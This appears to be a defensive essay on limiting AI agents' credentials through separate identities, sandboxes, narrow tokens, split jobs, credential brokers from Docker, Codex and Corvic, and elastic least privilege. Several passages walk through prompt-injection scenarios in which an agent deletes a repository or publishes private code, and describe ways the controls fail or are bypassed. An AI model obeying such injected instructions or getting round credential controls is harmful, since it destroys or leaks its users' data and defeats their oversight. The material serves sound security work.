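Agents inside workplace software are easy to miss for a different reason. Markovic (2026), *AI agents inherit employee access, and nobody's watching how they use it*, covers a report by Nudge Security, a security vendor, on agents that staff build in customer databases and project trackers. These agents often run on an employee's credentials and escape controls on both devices and accounts, because there may be no new program on the employee's laptop and no new account for an administrator to notice.

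Dashlane's *Misplaced Trust* surveyed 800 IT and security leaders and 3,000 workers in the United States, Britain and France, and found that employees were giving agents access to work accounts, often without the IT department's knowledge. Asking both groups was sensible, since IT managers cannot report access they don't know about. But Dashlane sells password managers, which handle these same credentials, and Nudge Security also has a commercial interest in the problem it describes, so the surveys are better evidence that the practice is common than of how common it is.

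### Whether a separate identity changes only the log

Suppose a company responds by creating an account for Ines's agent and copying her permissions to it. Arguably, nothing important has changed. The agent can still delete everything Ines can, a prompt injection can do the same damage, and the only difference is the name in the log.

On the first day, that is nearly true, but the company can now do things it couldn't before. If the agent starts deleting the wrong files at night, an administrator can disable its account without disabling Ines's. Infosys makes the related point that an organisation cannot revoke authority it cannot locate. The storage service can also apply a rule to the agent that would be intolerable for Ines, such as requiring approval for every deletion.

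The log also helps the company reduce the copied permissions. After a month, it may show that the agent used six of its two hundred rights. The company can then remove most of the others, taking care to keep any needed for tasks that come up once a year. When Ines and the agent share an account, the log mixes their activity, and nobody can tell which rights the agent has never used.

Giving an agent its own account also triggers access reviews that an agent with an inherited login does not go through. Managers may still approve the account without much thought, but the review lists it separately, so they can refuse it.

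The objection is stronger when nobody reviews the agent's account after it is set up. Ines's departure is an obvious time for the company to close her account, but an agent never leaves, so its account may keep its copied permissions for years after people stop using it. For a small team that will never read the log or trim the permissions, another permanent account could leave it worse off. Identities that expire when the program stops running, like Agyn's, avoid this particular problem.

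A separate identity can also increase an agent's access. If the agent has its own account but still runs in Ines's shell, it can use its own rights and her saved logins too. In the earlier notation, it has the union of the two sets, U ∪ A, but the company wanted the intersection. The log will show the agent's name only when the agent uses its own account, and a command that finds Ines's login first will still act as Ines. The new identity therefore restricts the agent only if somebody also blocks its access to her credentials.

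## Letting an agent use a credential without holding it

If Ines hides her repository token from the agent, the agent cannot leak the token, but it also cannot push her changes. She can avoid this choice by letting the agent use the token without holding it. A program holds a credential if it can copy the credential. To use one, it only needs a way to get a request authenticated with it, which does not always require a copy.

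The ssh-agent program described earlier works this way. Docker Sandboxes, a product from the container software company Docker, applies the same idea to AI agents. According to Docker's *Manage credentials*, processes in the sandbox can request signatures from the developer's ssh-agent but cannot read or copy the keys.

Somebody who copies a token can use it from any computer until it expires or its owner revokes it. An agent that can use a token without holding it depends on another program to authenticate each request, so the developer can cut the agent off by stopping that program. Until then, the agent can do almost as much damage as somebody who copied the token.

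The common remedies differ in what they take away from the agent.

| Remedy | What it removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | Some files and network destinations | Any credential inside the sandbox, which the agent can copy |
| Short-lived, narrow token | Time and scope | A token that the agent can copy and use until it expires |
| Split job | Write access for the agent that reads untrusted text | The agent's influence on the job that writes |
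| Credential broker | Possession | Use of the credential for every request the broker permits |

### Sandboxes

OpenAI's *Permissions* describes profiles that limit what Codex's commands can reach. A profile can let commands write in the project directory but block them from accessing any file ending in .env, or anything in ~/.ssh, where developers usually keep private keys. It can also list the hosts that commands may contact. Unlike the filter on environment variables, these rules cover saved logins, such as the token file in the earlier example.

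The rules are easy to switch off by accident. If any settings file that Codex loads contains the older sandbox_mode setting, Codex normally uses the older sandbox settings and ignores the profile, including its rule against reading .env files. Turning on network access also does not start the proxy that enforces the list of hosts. OpenAI notes that commands have unrestricted outbound access when the network is on and the proxy is off.

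A sandbox can also only include a credential or leave it out. If the agent's commands need a token and no other program can add it for them, the token has to be inside the sandbox, where the commands can copy it. Restricting network access leaves fewer places to send the copy, but an agent allowed to contact GitHub could still post a secret in a public comment there. In the attack that Invariant Labs demonstrated, the agent published private code through GitHub itself.

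### Narrow tokens and split jobs

A developer who has to leave a credential within an agent's reach can at least limit what it can do and how long it lasts. Parkinson and colleagues point out that GitHub lets software registered as a GitHub App obtain tokens that expire after an hour and work only for named repositories and permissions. As with temporary cloud credentials, the short lifetime hinders a thief more than it hinders the agent.

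OpenAI takes this approach with a key that it cannot hide. Customers who build on its hosted agent service can run the agent's code on their own machines, which need a key to connect to the service. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns that agent-generated code can read this key. OpenAI therefore limits the key to connecting an environment and tells customers to keep their more powerful application key elsewhere. The same precautions are sensible for any credential that has to stay in the agent's environment.

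A narrow token doesn't help much when one task involves both reading strangers' text and changing the repository, because the token must then allow both. Splitting the job gives the two rights to different programs. GitHub Agentic Workflows, the tool mentioned earlier that generates workflow files, does this in four steps:

1. The agent runs in a job whose token can read the repository but not change it.
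2. To post a comment or propose a change, the agent writes a structured description of the operation instead of sending it to GitHub.
3. A later job, which has write permission but runs no agent, compares the description with the kinds and number of operations that the workflow's author has allowed.
4. That job carries out the permitted operations and rejects the others.

The workflow's author approves a kind of operation in advance, but an individual comment may be posted without anyone reading it first. Suppose a workflow sorts bug reports and may add one label and one comment to each. A stranger's report could still lead the agent to choose the wrong label or write a misleading comment, but it could not get code into the main branch, because the later job has no instruction to put it there. If the permitted operation is a pull request, a human reviewer still has to notice any bad code.

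Splitting the work into two jobs suits tasks that end in a few predictable operations. It works poorly for an agent that pushes a fix, sees the build fail and tries again, because each attempt would require running both jobs again.

### A brokered request, step by step

A credential broker lets an agent keep write access without holding the credential. Varlock's *Credential proxy*, the documentation for a secrets tool, describes a broker as a trusted component that holds the real credentials and swaps them in at the network boundary. OpenAI recommends using a broker when its hosted agents access other companies' services. It warns that a secrets manager is not a substitute if its secrets end up in the agent's environment.

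Docker's design shows how the swap works. Suppose a developer wants a sandboxed agent to use a project tracker at api.example.com, which reads the API key from a header called X-Api-Key.

1. The developer stores the key on the host, normally in the operating system's keychain, and specifies the tracker's address, the header and a variable name.
2. Docker sets that variable inside the sandbox to a generated placeholder.
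3. A command that the agent runs reads the variable and sends a request with the placeholder in the header.
4. A proxy on the host intercepts the request and checks whether its destination is one the developer specified.
5. If the destination and header both match, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key and forwards the request.
6. The tracker checks the key and replies. The proxy searches the reply for the key and masks any copy it finds before passing the reply to the sandbox.

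```
Leaving the sandbox:     X-Api-Key: sbx-cs-4c1e
Arriving at the tracker: X-Api-Key: (the real key)
```

If the agent sends the placeholder to another server, that server receives a useless string. If the agent prints its environment, the output contains only the same placeholder, so the attacks described earlier that read keys from variables would yield nothing of value here.

The proxy has to decrypt an encrypted request before it can change a header. Docker does not substitute credentials in unencrypted requests, because anyone on the network path could read the key.

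According to an earlier version of Docker's *Manage credentials*, the proxy replaced the placeholder wherever it appeared in a request. This worked for services that expect a key in the request body, but an agent could have put the placeholder in a comment, and the proxy would have published the real key. Docker now replaces the placeholder only in specified headers, which is safer but doesn't work for services that expect the key in the body.

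The proxy has to mask the key in replies because a service may repeat a request's headers in an error message. It recognises the key in its original form and in three common encodings. It could miss a key that the service split across two fields, and it does not inspect WebSocket messages, which some services use for continuous communication. Docker says this filtering cannot guarantee that a secret stays hidden.

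A broker needs a sandbox to be of much use. fnox can start an agent with placeholders in its environment, but its *Credential proxy* warns that this does not stop other access by the same user. Without a sandbox, the agent could run the developer's own tools and find the saved logins. Docker's proxy can also get a key by running a program on the host. Docker advises keeping that program out of any directory the sandbox can write to, because the agent could otherwise alter the program and have the host run it.

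The agent may still be able to call the broker in ways nobody planned. ZenML, which makes software for machine-learning pipelines, notes this about its own demonstration, where the agent can see the temporary password for the proxy. A prompt injection could lead the agent to call the proxy directly, but it still would not obtain the service's token.

### Approving a destination

Docker's broker can also require something close to explicit authorisation. Docker packages agents and their settings as kits. When a kit from outside Docker needs a credential, the developer must approve both the credential and the domains that may receive it. Docker saves the answer in a file, which the developer can edit later. If the developer declines, or if nobody is present to answer, the sandbox starts without the credential.

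By the five tests used earlier, this decision names the kit and the resource, comes before the access, allows refusal, leaves a record and can be withdrawn, but it does not state a purpose. Docker's own kits skip the approval. A secret stored for a service is available to all of the developer's sandboxes unless the developer ties it to one.

An agent can still inherit a developer's authority through a broker. For GitHub, Docker suggests having the proxy fetch the token GitHub's command-line tool already uses on the host. The agent never receives this token, but its requests carry the rights the developer obtained for other work.

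### Codex's masking and its fallback

Codex can also act as a broker. Daniel Vaughan's *Codex CLI MITM Hooks* (2026) describes rules for Codex's network proxy that remove any authorisation header the agent supplied and insert a real token from a variable or file. Removing the agent's header also blocks a theft in which an outsider plants text containing their own key for a permitted service, and the agent uses that key to upload the developer's files to the outsider's account.

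Somebody has to write those rules, whereas credential masking does a similar job with built-in rules. In October 2026, OpenAI extended masking to commands that Codex runs on remote machines. Navigara's *viyatb-oai* (2026), a page that tracks one Codex programmer's work, reproduces OpenAI's notes on the changes. Since 15 October, commands in Bash, a common shell, have received placeholders in place of credentials on Linux and macOS, and the proxy inserts the real credentials into requests to matching destinations.

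A second change that day covered login shells in Zsh, the default shell on macOS. Login shells could undo Codex's environment policy, as described earlier. With masking, Codex runs the user's startup files, replaces the credentials they export, and then starts the agent's command.

If Codex cannot mask credentials because it doesn't support the shell or the way the shell starts, it issues a warning and runs the command with the real credentials. It does the same for credential providers that the user has configured. But it stops the command if it cannot restore a protected copy of the shell's environment. The tests for the change cover modes that remove an unmasked credential or reject the command, so a stricter policy appears possible.

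The fallback has a practical purpose, since a command that suddenly lost its credentials would cause the same confusion that drew complaints about Codex's minimal environment in 2025. But a developer who believes masking is on may leave a production key in the shell, and the warning may go unseen in an unattended job. Docker made the opposite choice for credentials without an approval, which fits Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults better but causes some jobs to fail.

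OpenAI also fixed a flaw in how masking worked with request rules. If a service had more than one address and a developer wrote rules for only one, an agent could send its request to another, and the proxy would still insert the real credential. Since 9 October, Codex has refused such requests.

### A vendor's test of its own vault

In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested whether a broker keeps credentials out of an agent's reach. The broker was Corvic Security Vault, a product of their employer, Corvic AI. Code that an agent runs there receives only the name of a connector, such as GitHub, and the vault adds the credential to requests sent to that connector's address.

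They ran two experiments on 27 September 2026 in the product's sandbox, one with a connector for GitHub and one for FRED, an economic data service. They made 16 checks in total and wrote down the expected result of each beforehand. Some checks looked for credentials in environment variables, in the headers that the code had prepared and in 12 common file locations. Others tested whether the vault would attach the credential to requests sent to unrelated services, including "echo" services that return whatever they receive.

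All 16 checks gave the expected result. A request to GitHub succeeded although the code had supplied no credential, and the echo services received no credential. OpenAI's API rejected a request as unauthenticated while the GitHub connector was attached. The sandbox could not reach Amazon's or Google's cloud metadata services.

The successful GitHub request matters because a sandbox with no credentials and no network would have passed most of the other checks. The FRED request failed because the connector was set up to send its key in a header, but FRED expects the key in the web address. Kenney and colleagues scored this separately, as a configuration fault that exposed nothing. That is fair, but it means only the GitHub connector was shown to work while keeping its credential hidden.

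The experiments also did not test attacks, such as steering an agent with a prompt injection, redirecting a request to another server or taking over a permitted destination. Kenney and colleagues acknowledge these gaps and call the study small. The study is reasonable evidence that the vault does its basic job in ordinary conditions.

Their own ratings of the remaining risks are more modest than the 16 out of 16. On a scale that runs to 25, they lowered the risk of an agent finding a credential in its environment from 20 to 4, the risk of prompt injection from 25 to 12, and the risk of a connector having too many rights only from 20 to 15. These ratings are judgements, not measurements, but their order is plausible because hiding a token does not reduce what it can do.

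### Deleting a repository through a broker

Suppose a broker adds a developer's GitHub token to every request for GitHub's API. The token includes permission to delete repositories, which the developer once needed for a clean-up. An agent reads a stranger's issue and follows a hidden instruction to request the deletion of a repository. The broker adds the token because the request is going to GitHub's API, and GitHub deletes the repository even though the token never leaked.

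To prevent this, the broker has to check what the request would do as well as where it is going. A web request has a method, such as GET to read or DELETE to remove, and a path that identifies the resource. GitHub deletes a repository when it receives a DELETE request for the path /repos/owner/name. Several rules could apply to such a request.

| Rule at the broker | Would it stop the deletion? | Legitimate work it would break |
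|---|---|---|
| Allow only GET | Yes | Comments, pull requests and pushes, and also downloading code with git, which uses another method |
| Refuse DELETE everywhere | Yes | Removing a label or a merged branch through the API |
| Refuse DELETE when the path is a whole repository | Yes | Cleaning up temporary repositories after a test |
| Allow only paths within one repository | Only for other repositories | Fixes that involve two repositories |

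Refusing DELETE requests for a whole repository is the best of these options against this danger, because few agents need to delete repositories. Codex's proxy can match individual requests in roughly this way, and OpenAI's *codex-network-proxy* also describes a broader "limited" mode intended for read-only access.

However, the same token may allow the agent to make a private repository public or transfer it to another account. The developer has to anticipate each of these operations and write a rule for it. Some operations also can't be distinguished by method and path. A push that overwrites a branch's history goes to the same address as an ordinary push, and GitHub's GraphQL interface accepts reads and changes at one address with one method. The broker would have to interpret the request body, or the developer would have to rely on GitHub's own branch protection.

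A list of permitted requests is safer than a list of forbidden ones, but like the narrow GitHub token described earlier, it can block tasks it wasn't made for. A list made for summarising issues would stop the same agent from fixing a failing build.

Replacing the stored token with one that cannot delete repositories would be simpler than these rules, and usually better. But with GitHub's narrower tokens, the permission to change a repository's settings also allows deleting it, so an agent that manages settings can delete repositories unless a rule at the broker blocks it. Kenney and colleagues recommend checking the request's method and path outside the model and requiring a person's approval for deletions. A request to approve deleting a named repository would be rare and easy to understand, unlike most prompts that developers now approve by habit.

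### Authority that changes with the task

Task-scoped credentials are meant to replace a single set of rights for every task. When a task starts, an issuer creates a credential for that task alone, such as a one-hour token that can read issues in one repository. The build fix would get a different token. This works when somebody can predict what the task will need. Parkinson and colleagues note that the prediction can be too broad or too narrow, and an agent may find halfway through that the fault is in another repository.

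Their proposal, elastic least privilege, lets an agent's authority grow during the task and shrink afterwards. The agent starts with a small baseline and can request more rights within limits its owner has set. Each extra right expires automatically. In their example, read rights last at most an hour and write rights at most 20 minutes. A ceiling forbids some operations altogether, including deleting a repository. The agent in the hard case could therefore get permission to push a fix but never to delete the repository.

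Extra rights also use up a budget while the agent holds them. The cost per minute is:

```
cost = s × (h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + ...)
s = 1 / (1 − φ)
```

Here w is the power of each right, with suggested values of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The factor h starts at 1 and rises when the agent makes many requests in a short time. The value φ measures how close the session is to a forbidden combination of abilities. The main forbidden combination is reading untrusted text, reading sensitive data, and being able to change something or send information out. When the session has one of these three abilities, φ is 1/3 and s is 1.5. When it has two, s is 3, and the issuer always refuses the third.

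In their example, an agent that has access to public issues, which count as untrusted text, must fix a build in a public repository. Read access uses 1.5 units a minute from a budget of 600. Read and write access together use 12 a minute, because writing to a public repository is also a way to send information out. The agent holds read access for six minutes, adds write access for another six and then gives up both. This uses 93 units, slightly more than the basic rates imply, because the second request raises h. Holding both rights for 20 minutes from the start would have used 240.

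In the example, the agent then receives an injected instruction to collect private code and publish it. It gains read access to eight private repositories, one a minute, while the rate at which it uses its budget rises from 3.5 to 49.3 units a minute. It does not have enough budget left for the ninth. The owner receives a single request that eventually covers 22 repositories, which looks odd for an agent meant to summarise issues. When the budget runs out, the issuer withdraws all eight rights.

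By then the agent has had access to each repository for at least 11 minutes, long enough to read it. The budget only limits how much the agent can collect. The ceiling prevents publication by blocking the agent's attempts to open a public pull request, even after its read rights have ended, because the private code may still be in its conversation.

The same ceiling would block a developer who wanted the agent to read public issues and then move private code into a public repository. The owner would have to approve an exception or pass a cleaned version of the material to a separate session. Elastic privilege blocks fewer legitimate tasks than a fixed rule does, but some of the most useful tasks require rights that are dangerous in combination.

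Parkinson and colleagues present a design and a short simulation with illustrative values. Nobody has yet shown that agents would use fewer rights when they can see how much of their budget each one takes. The earlier experiment with privilege labels gives some reason for optimism, since the labels made most models slower to choose powerful tools, but it involved no budget. The issuer enforces the limits, so they do not depend on the agent's cooperation.

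They depend on every route to a resource passing through the issuer. Parkinson and colleagues call this their most demanding assumption, and say one way it fails is when tools already contain credentials. If the agent runs in a shell where a developer has logged in to GitHub, it can use that login without drawing on its budget, and the issuer cannot withdraw that access.
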